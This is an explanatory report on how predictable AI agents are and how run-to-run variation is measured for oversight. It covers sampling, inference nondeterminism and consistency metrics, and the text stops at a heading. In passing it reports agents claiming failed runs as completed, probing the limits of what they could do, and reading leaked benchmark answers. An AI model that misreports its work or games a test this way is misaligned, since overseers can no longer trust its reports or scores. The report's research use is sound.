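# Predictability of AI agents: measuring and limiting variation in behaviour for oversight and safe deployment

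## What predictability means for an AI agent, and where variation comes from

An AI agent consists of an AI model, usually a large language model, and the software that runs it, called the harness. It works on a task through a series of actions with tools, such as searching files, running programs, filling in web forms or sending messages. The model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, passes the results back to the model, and can stop the work. A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to stop. Predictability is how well the people responsible for an agent can say in advance what it will do, cost and achieve. Published comparisons of agents mostly report average capability instead, which is the share of tasks an agent completes, averaged over many tasks and runs.

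Two agents can get the same score on a test that reports only the success rate, yet differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose a company is choosing between two agents to enter 1,000 supplier invoices a week for payment, and each gets 90% of them right. Agent A gets every invoice in a foreign currency wrong, which is a tenth of the total, and gets all the others right. Agent B has a one in ten chance of getting any invoice wrong, whatever the invoice looks like.

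With A, the overseer only needs to send foreign invoices to a clerk. The clerk handles 100 invoices a week, the agent handles the other 900 unattended, and no mistakes get through. No such rule exists for B. A clerk who checks 100 of B's invoices will find about ten mistakes and leave about 90 in the other 900, so finding them all requires checking all 1,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

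A is easy to supervise only because somebody noticed the pattern in the currencies. If its failures had followed a feature that nobody recorded, a new invoice would look as risky from A as from B. Repeated runs can also reduce B's errors but not A's, because B's mistakes are independent of each other, while A makes the same mistake on every run of the same invoice. If the company runs B three times on each invoice and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% at most.

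Real agents fall between the two. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) tested an agent that builds data-processing programs and found that 78% of tasks had the same outcome on every run. The other 22% passed on some runs and failed on others, even though the overall pass rate stayed within 4 percentage points.

### What an overseer needs to know beforehand

People oversee agents in three ways, and each depends on a different piece of advance knowledge.

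The overseer may approve actions before they happen, with the harness pausing before a payment or a deletion to wait for approval. To do this, the overseer has to know which actions are worth pausing for and roughly what approving them will lead to. The harness should pause agent A at foreign invoices, but it would have to pause agent B everywhere or not at all.

The overseer may also watch a run in progress and stop it if something looks wrong, which requires knowing roughly what a normal run looks like. An hour without a result suggests a problem if runs usually take ten minutes, but not if they take anywhere from five minutes to a day.

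An auditor reads the records of finished runs and needs to know which ones to examine and whether a failure will recur when the case is replayed. When A fails on an invoice, the auditor can replay the case and study the failure. But when B fails, nine out of ten replays come out right, so an auditor who has just changed a setting can't tell from one correct replay whether the change fixed the fault.

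How much predictability matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that people can put up with unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, because somebody reviews each result, but not from a system that works alone.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

People use "predictability" for at least four properties: repeated runs agree with each other, an outsider can forecast the agent's behaviour, the agent can predict its own failures, and the worst case has a known limit. These are easy to confuse because a well-made machine tends to have all four, but an agent can have any one without the others.

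An agent can be consistent, the field's usual term for agreement between runs, and still be unpredictable. An invoice agent might always give the same answer for the same file, but base that answer on an accident of the file's layout, such as a stray space. Nobody could say how it would treat a file it had not seen. It might also report full confidence every time, and a misread decimal point could make it pay a hundred times the right amount.

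Forecasting from outside is the sense of predictability closest to what an overseer wants. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates it with six imaginary driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a simple curve fitted to that feature predicts it well. Another's depends on fog in the same way, and predicting two more requires both features. The last two would need a much more complicated formula, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger could decide sensibly whether to get into the first car but could only guess about the last, even though their average performance is the same.

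A forecast of this kind can be good even if the agent lacks the other properties. Suppose a car completes 98% of trips in clear weather and half of its trips in fog. The overseer knows not to use it in fog. Two trips through the same fog may still end differently, the car gives no warning before it fails, and a failed trip may kill someone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that full prediction of behaviour is often impractical and sometimes undesirable, since people use these systems partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. The forecast only has to cover whether the result will be good and safe.

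Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in a narrow sense, to mean an agent's self-knowledge. An agent is predictable in this sense if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success and is higher on the runs that succeed. Such an agent could be erratic from run to run and still label each result correctly as sound or doubtful. However, they collected the ratings by asking each agent after it had finished, which is early enough to help an auditor but too late for someone who had to approve a payment halfway through. Agents may also lack this knowledge altogether. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) counted 949 failed runs in its experiments, and in 665 of them the agent reported the task as completed.

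Controls outside the model can limit the worst case. If the harness gives an agent read-only access to the files and a budget of 20 dollars, the agent can still waste the money and produce useless output, but it can't delete the files or exceed the budget, however erratic, opaque or overconfident it is.

The rest of this report uses "consistency" for agreement between runs and keeps "predictability" for the overseer's ability to foresee.

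### Describing variation in numbers

A few statistics recur in this subject, and one set of invented figures is enough to explain them. Say an agent does the same task ten times and takes, in minutes:

4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 54

The ten runs took 100 minutes in total, so the mean, which is the total divided by the number of runs, is 10 minutes. No run took close to 10 minutes. The median, the middle of the ordered list, is 5 minutes.

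The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 215.6. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 14.7 minutes. Whether that is a lot depends on how long the task takes, so it helps to divide the standard deviation by the mean. This gives the coefficient of variation, which is 1.47 here and would be 0.14 without the 54-minute run. For comparison, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, ran the same conversational prompts 20 times each on two models and got coefficients of variation in output length between 0.10 and 0.47 for plain text without tools.

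A percentile is the value that a given share of runs stay at or below. The 90th percentile of the list is 6 minutes, since nine of the ten runs took 6 minutes or less. The 95th and 99th percentiles are both 54 minutes, because only one run took longer than 6 minutes. Ten runs provide very little information about what happens once in a hundred runs.

The single long run accounts for 54% of the total time and about 90% of the variance. When rare, very large values dominate in this way, the distribution has a heavy tail. Human heights don't have a heavy tail. No adult is ten times as tall as the average, so measuring one more person barely changes the mean. With a heavy tail, one more observation can change the mean greatly. In the example, an eleventh run of 450 minutes would raise it from 10 minutes to 50.

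Averages are also misleading when an agent's runs fall into two distinct groups. *Read and Ignore* (2026) left agents largely to direct themselves in simulated public-service work. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, either finished the task quickly or kept working in the files for the whole run. Runs of average length are therefore rare for this model, so the average is a poor basis for planning oversight.

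### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal. By convention, temperature zero means always choosing the token with the highest score.

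If the most likely token had a probability of 99% at every step, sampling would pick it every time in a 1,000-token text only about once in 23,000 attempts. Agents often write far more than 1,000 tokens in a run, so at ordinary temperatures two runs of the same task practically never produce the same text.

Setting the temperature to zero removes only some of the variation in an agent's behaviour, and it can make benchmark scores vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 real software faults, using three models and two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at zero. The overall score still varied at least as much between repetitions of the benchmark at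 temperature zero, and with one combination of model and harness the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness solved 31.4% of tasks at the recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Another model in the same study, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both settings, with 63.5% and 63.8%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) offers an explanation for losses like DeepSWE-preview's. The single most likely text may be a failure when many slightly less likely ones would have succeeded, and a model that always takes the top token never reaches them.

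### Differences that remain at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different texts even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens for each answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

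The cause is rounding when computers add. They store numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions affects what is lost: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model's scores come from a very large number of such sums.

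Researchers disagree about why the order changes from one request to the next. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed the change to the scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics processor, which determines which numbers are combined first. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor and got bit-for-bit identical results.

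Their own explanation is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up their sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer one customer receives can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This account also fits Yuan and colleagues' measurements, since they varied the batch size and the type and number of processors rather than just repeating one set-up.

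A tiny rounding error matters only where two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Answering the same question under a different set-up, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead. Models that write out long reasoning encounter many such near-ties. In their tests at temperature zero across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. For a model of similar size without the long reasoning, the figures were under 2 points and about 200 tokens. Doing the arithmetic with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones eliminated the variation on these problems for both models.

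Thinking Machines Lab removed the differences another way, by rewriting the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a test on a smaller model, the better of two versions of the rewritten kernels increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built a deterministic mode on this work. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the rewritten kernels still give different results on different types of processor, and sets out a method for making those results agree.

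Differently worded texts can give the same answer, so 80 different texts may contain fewer than 80 different answers. For example, "Queens" and "New York City" can both be true because Queens is in New York City. An overseer needs to know how often a change of wording leads to a change of action.

### Tools, websites and the harness

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and this can change between runs. Pages fail to load, connections time out, and buttons move. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* that such events can change the outcome for agents that use a web browser, independently of the agent's decisions. They also cite tests in which realistic network failures cut success rates significantly. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20% and found that most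 models coped well. The two results need not conflict, because a half-loaded web page is harder to recognise as a fault than an error message, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

The harness also adds variation, often in places that are overlooked. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* examined how an agent's commands reach the program that executes them, and found that one method of launching commands altered characters such as quotation marks. In a set of 67 tasks chosen to contain text at risk, models without a separate tool for writing files passed between 4 and 11 with that method, and between 38 and 46 with a method that altered nothing. Instructions to the agent can also be damaged before it starts. Of 46 instructions passed on a command line, 33 were cut off at the first line break. To an overseer, these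 faults would look like erratic behaviour by the model, even though the model had done nothing unusual.

### The wording of the instruction

People phrase the same request in different ways. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", in an example from Rabanser and colleagues, who found that sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models. They thought it odd that models could handle real technical failures gracefully but have trouble when a request was reworded.

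*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) tested agents on about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions. Some variants reworded the question with synonyms or paraphrase. Others kept the wording but changed the order or formatting, or added distracting material. Agents changed their answers about 20 percentage points more often when questions were reworded than when only the presentation changed, and rewording had the larger effect in 64 of 68 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. An overseer who varies only the layout of an agent's instructions is therefore likely to underestimate how much its behaviour varies.

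*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that most research on paraphrase has used single questions, but an agent that misreads its instruction carries that mistake into every later action.

In *Read and Ignore*, each model kept its general type of behaviour when the prompt was reworded. One kept producing documents and never stopped on its own, while another re-read files and wrote almost nothing. But the rates of specific behaviours changed a great deal. Under the original wording, one model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run probing the boundaries of what it could do, compared with 0.0 to 0.1 under another wording. Someone who had measured boundary probing only under that second wording would have approved the agent without concern. In the education scenario, a different model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs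 with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. These percentages are rough because there were only ten runs per wording, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a change from 0% to 100%.

### Small differences that grow

Small errors tend to build up over an agent's run, rather than average out as they do in ordinary measurement, because everything the model writes becomes part of what it reads next. One changed word shifts the odds for the words that follow, which can lead to a different command. That command returns different information, so the model bases its next steps on different facts in each run.

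Bjarnason and colleagues followed one such case. Two runs at temperature zero had the same task, a change to Django, a widely used web framework, and their first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, one run began a sentence about searching for a particular piece of code, and the other began one about checking the source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, which gave it a wider view of the code, and solved the task.

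One pair of runs can't prove that the 94th token determined the outcome, since the two had many later chances to diverge. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern that runs diverge early. Across the models, the first difference appeared within the first 1% of a run, which leaves the other 99% for it to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to show more variation for this reason, though they didn't test tasks of different lengths.

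### Why exact repetition does not make an agent predictable

If an engineer removes every source of variation on this list that can be removed, by using temperature zero, kernels that always add in the same order, one type of processor, and recorded replies from the tools, the same input gives the same run every time. An auditor can then replay a failure exactly, and a tester can see what a software change did. But this applies only to inputs that are identical to the last character, and an overseer almost never faces those, because new work, such as next week's invoices, brings new inputs.

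*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) tested a small reasoning model at temperature zero by making small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. These changes were much smaller than those caused by changing a word. Typically, the original and altered runs produced the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then at some step the difference changed one token, and the texts quickly diverged. About a tenth of the pairs did not follow this pattern.

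The paper describes this as chaos, in the sense physicists use for weather. The label is a little loose, because the paper reports that the separation came in jumps, while textbook chaos grows smoothly. The model was also tiny by current standards, and users can't make that kind of small change by typing. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often this would affect a large agent in use. It does show that a system with no randomness can produce quite different texts from nearly equal inputs, and that the first stretch of output may give no sign of the difference.

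Making agent B repeatable would not be enough to make it manageable. Suppose the company removed the rounding differences, saved the random draws from B's first run on each invoice, and reused them whenever that invoice came back. B would then give the same result for a given invoice every time, but it would still fail on about a tenth of invoices. A clerk could see nothing on the page that set those invoices apart, so nobody could write a rule to route them to a person. Running B three times and taking a vote would no longer help, because all three results would be the same. Temperature zero would also make B repeatable, and it could reduce the number of failures if the most likely text is usually right, or increase it if B lost as much as DeepSWE-preview did. But repeatability alone would not tell the clerk which invoices the remaining failures were on. Agent A was manageable because its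 mistakes followed the currency, which anyone can read off an invoice before the agent starts.

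## Measuring whether success and actions repeat

Agents A and B both score 90% on a test that runs each task once. The difference between them appears only when each agent processes the same invoice several times. Two measures capture it. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed.

If an agent has probability p of completing a task, and its runs don't influence each other, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks. Agent A has p = 1 on nine tenths of the invoices and p = 0 on the rest, which are foreign, so at k = 5 both measures come to 0.90. Agent B has p = 0.9 on every invoice. Its pass@5 is 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999, and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵ = 0.59.

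Researchers were already using pass@k to score models that write programs when Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024. They introduced it with τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test in which an agent serves simulated customers. Many customers bring a company the same request, and each gets one run, so the company wants every run to succeed.

Both measures can be estimated from a modest number of runs by counting. Suppose an agent succeeds on four of five runs. Six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

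A high pass@k helps only if there is a way to tell a good run from a bad one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on a million flights the agents never saw. Taking the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than taking one, but this worked because they first threw out attempts that broke the task's rules on data. The ten runs that broke the rules, out of 312 in the main comparison, included the seven highest scores, so someone choosing by score alone would tend to pick one of them. Agent B's invoices don't come with a score, so a clerk could find the correct one among five versions only by working out the right entry, which is the job the agent was meant to do.

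### Outcome consistency

Both pass@k and pass^k go up when an agent simply gets better at its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a separate number for whether outcomes repeat. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. With five runs, only three scores are possible:

| Successes out of five | Score for the task |
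|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every time scores as high for consistency as one that succeeds every time. An airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and refuses it on two, an example from Rabanser and colleagues, scores 0.04.

The formula (2p − 1)² rescales the variance of a pass-or-fail result. That variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and the score equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the score is also one minus twice the chance of disagreement. Agent A scores 1. Agent B scores 0.64 because two of its runs on the same invoice disagree 18% of the time.

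With only a few runs, an agent will on average look more consistent than it is. The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the observed share of successes, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/K over K runs. This variance raises the average score by 4p(1 − p)/K. For example, an agent that decides by tossing a coin has a true score of zero. In five runs, it gets the same result every time with probability 2/32, a four-to-one split with probability 10/32 and a three-to-two split with probability 20/32, so its average score is 0.2. With three runs, the average would be 0.33. Agent B, whose true score is 0.64, would average 0.71 over five runs.

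The researchers chose this version deliberately. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where they update their results, an earlier formula estimated a population's variance from a sample. With their scaling, this gave zero to every task whose runs were not unanimous. The corrected formula describes only the runs that took place. An overseer cares mostly about further runs, and can undo the bias by multiplying the score's distance from 1 by K/(K − 1). For agent B, 1 − 0.288 × 5/4 gives back 0.64.

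### Comparing the actions of two runs

Two runs may reach the same result by different routes, which matters to anyone who approves actions one by one or audits the record afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues score routes in two ways, one for which types of action the agent takes and one for their order. (They also score how evenly the runs use time and money.) Suppose an invoice agent takes four steps on each of three runs:

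| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open invoice | look up supplier | check total | pay |
| 2 | open invoice | check total | look up supplier | pay |
| 3 | open invoice | look up supplier | look up supplier | pay |

The action-type score ignores order and looks at each type's share of the run. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of shares are. If P and Q are the shares in two runs and M is the average of the two, the divergence is

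½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum goes over all the action types. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. The consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. Runs 1 and 2 have identical shares, so this pair scores 1. In run 3, looking up the supplier makes up half of the actions and checking the total makes up none. Its divergence from run 1 is 0.16, so that pair scores 0.84.

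The order score uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer run puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the average of these scaled distances. Turning run 1 into run 2 requires replacing two of the four steps, which gives a score of 0.5. Turning run 1 into run 3 requires replacing one, which gives 0.75.

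The order score rates run 3 as closer to run 1 than run 2 is, even though the agent paid without checking the total in run 3 and only did the same things in a different order in run 2. Most auditors would rank them the other way round. The action-type score ranks this pair correctly, but it counts types of action and not what they were applied to. If the agent paid 100 dollars in one run and 10,000 dollars in another by the same steps, the two runs would score 1.

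Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that tries different routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They suggest leaving out the two route scores where this flexibility matters more than ease of auditing.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run calculations, and a program compares the short final answer with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds in an airline's database, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only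 the other 26.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, using one harness per benchmark. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran with their makers' defaults. The researchers note that setting the temperature to zero may overstate the consistency of agents that perform best at a higher temperature. The different settings also make it hard to compare reasoning models with the others, since temperature could account for part of any difference in consistency.

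On the current tracker, outcome consistency averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across agents. This means that two runs of the same task ended differently about three times in ten for the least consistent agent and about one time in ten for the most consistent.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for that model, released in April 2026. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 60.3% and 0.795 for a model from December 2025. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 20.5% and 0.761 for the oldest model in the study.

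These success rates match 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives them, so the tracker seems to hold three runs of each airline task (26 × 3 = 78) rather than five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the consistency scores correspond to runs disagreeing on five, six and seven of the 26 tasks.

On that reading, GPT-5.5 completed 23 or 24 of the tasks at least once, but only 18 or 19 every time. Claude 3 Haiku completed at most three every time and failed at least 16 every time. Over two years of development, the number of successful runs nearly quadrupled, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell from seven to five, a change small enough to be due to chance. An overseer would still see a great difference between the two models, but it hardly affects their outcome consistency scores, because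 a task that an agent always fails counts as just as consistent as one it always completes.

A few runs are also too few to rank agents reliably. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Runs of a single pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107 on the study's accuracy score, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were only 0.0095 apart. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. These results come from one task, and a benchmark with many tasks averages out some of the noise, but not all. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that the headline score in Bjarnason and colleagues' benchmark experiment still varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run was counted.

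### Similar actions in a varying order

The 15 agents on the tracker score between 0.77 and 0.90 for action types and between 0.58 and 0.78 for order. They choose much the same kinds of action each time but arrange them differently. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of a basic limitation in how agents plan.

The evidence for that last step is thin. An action that appears in only one of two runs requires at least one edit, so it lowers the order score at least as much as the action-type score. The order score therefore can't be the higher of the two, and only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents. For these agents the gap is between 0.09 and 0.19. In a run of 20 actions, swapping two neighbouring actions lowers the order score by 0.1 and leaves the action-type score unchanged, so the gap is equivalent to one or two such swaps. The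 order score treats all these swaps alike, although some would be serious, such as paying before checking the total, and others make no difference, like the one between runs 1 and 2 above.

### Model size and progress over time

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally more robust and better at judging their own work, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their behaviour varies more from run to run.

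Google's models fit the finding, but not the explanation that larger models vary more because they have more routes to choose from. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google includes two pairs of a Pro model and a smaller Flash model of a similar date, each tested on both benchmarks. In all four comparisons, the Flash model's outcome consistency was higher than the Pro model's, equal to it, or at most about 0.01 lower. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 0.86 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.79. If the explanation were right, the Pro models should have lower order scores, but their scores were higher in three comparisons and equal in the fourth.

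Over the 24 months the study covers, success rates rose steadily, but overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' self-assessment) rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Google's models are again a partial exception. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency on GAIA rose from 0.73 to 0.83, while the order score fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A customer would therefore find the newer model's answers more consistent, but an auditor reading its records would find the order of its actions less so.

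Flaws in a test can also make an agent look consistent. When the researchers audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents could get the correct answers from a file left in the working directory and from copies of the benchmark on the web, and an agent that looks up the answer gets it right every time. The agent also failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and these repeated failures would have counted as perfect consistency too. The researchers have since fixed both problems.

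### Does consistency simply follow capability?

Rabanser and colleagues themselves raise the objection that, if agents keep improving, there would be little reason to measure consistency separately. An agent that always succeeds is always consistent, so consistency should follow from that improvement.

How much room a given success rate leaves for consistency to vary is a matter of arithmetic. Call the average success rate a, and let V be the variance of p from one task to another. Averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks gives

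outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4V.

If every task has the same chance of success, as with agent B, V is zero and the score has its lowest value, (2a − 1)². If every task either always succeeds or always fails, as with agent A, the score is 1.

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 1 |

At 60% success, knowing the success rate says almost nothing about consistency. At 99% it nearly settles the matter, as the objection predicts.

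Today's agents use a good part of the available range. These are some of the results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, next to the lowest score possible at each success rate:

| Success on GAIA | Lowest possible | Measured outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 25.7% | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| 33.2% | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 62.8% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| 68.5% | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 79.2% | 0.34 | 0.84 |

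Across all 15 agents, the correlation between success rate and outcome consistency is only about 0.3. The agents with the lowest and highest success rates have the same consistency, and two agents with similar success rates, 62.8% and 68.5%, have very different consistency.

V depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Adding trivially easy or impossible tasks would raise an agent's score, because the agent would get the same result on them every time. Outcome consistency is therefore useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, but a score of 0.84 on GAIA doesn't show how consistently an agent would handle invoices.

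The two kinds of agent still differ at 99%, even though the range is narrow. Suppose both A and B improve until they get 990 of the week's 1,000 invoices right. If A's ten errors all fall on invoices in one rare currency, a clerk can catch them by checking ten invoices. To catch B's ten errors, the clerk still has to check all 1,000. Without checks, either agent would now cause ten wrong payments a week instead of 100, which some companies would accept.

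The two kinds of agent also have different pass^k scores at high success rates. At 97% success, pass^5 is 0.86 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task and 0.97 for one that always fails the same 3% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this objection holds only at the limit of perfect accuracy, and that agents are far from it. They expect this to last, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Agents are indeed far from the limit on GAIA and τ-bench, where the best succeed about 80% of the time, but the reply is weaker elsewhere. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a comparison of coding agents in which the best pairing succeeded on 97.8% of its attempts at a sample of software faults, and at that rate outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.91. The point about harder benchmarks helps researchers more than overseers, because an agent can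 get close to perfect on a fixed job, such as processing a company's invoices, while still failing new benchmarks.

In *New Paper*, an article on an earlier draft of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they could be wrong. One is that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it. Another is that reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

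They also concede that accuracy might become high enough that it no longer matters whether the remaining failures are predictable. For agents working alone on high-stakes tasks, they put that point between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. At 1,000 invoices a week, 99.9% accuracy means one wrong payment a week, and 99.999% means about one every two years.

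## Variation in running time, tokens and cost

An agent that enters every invoice correctly may still take two minutes on one run and an hour on the next, and the price of a run can vary just as much. This variation makes it harder to set a budget or promise a completion date in advance. Running time also matters to an overseer watching runs in progress, because a run that goes on much longer than usual may be stuck.

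However, unusual spending is a poor warning sign for some of the worst mistakes. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that wrong entries and deletions use few tokens but can do harm far out of proportion to their cost. For example, a run that deletes the wrong folder may well be shorter and cheaper than a normal one.

### Resource consistency

Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of variation with a measure they call resource consistency. For each task, they take the coefficient of variation of every resource they record, such as money, time and the number of calls, over the repeated runs. They average these coefficients and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1:

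resource consistency = exp(−average coefficient of variation).

Identical runs score 1. The earlier example of ten running times, nine of 4 to 6 minutes and one of 54, has a coefficient of variation of 1.47, so it scores exp(−1.47) = 0.23. Without the 54-minute run it would score 0.87.

The lowest possible score depends on the number of runs. Rabanser and colleagues describe a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. The coefficients of variation are 0.96 for tokens and 0.88 for tool calls, which gives a score of 0.40. The score isn't lower, despite the fiftyfold difference in tokens, because the coefficient of variation of two positive numbers can't exceed 1. With five runs it can't exceed 2, so the score can't fall below 0.14, however much the runs differ.

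Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs towards the score, to keep variation in cost separate from failure. This leaves out the runs an overseer has most reason to worry about. Suppose four runs succeed at a cost of 1 dollar each, while a fifth repeats a useless step and fails after costing 9 dollars. The four successful runs score 1, but all five together would score 0.29. The researchers also stopped each run after 10 minutes on GAIA and 5 minutes on τ-bench, which limited how long a successful run could be.

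Fan and colleagues found that coding agents' failed attempts used four times as many resources on average as their successful ones (cited in Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026, *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*).

Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably lower resource consistency on GAIA than on τ-bench, even when they excluded failures. They attribute this to the open web, where the number of steps needed to find an answer depends on what the agent comes across. For most models, resource consistency was also lower on GAIA's harder questions.

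### Four runs on each of 500 problems

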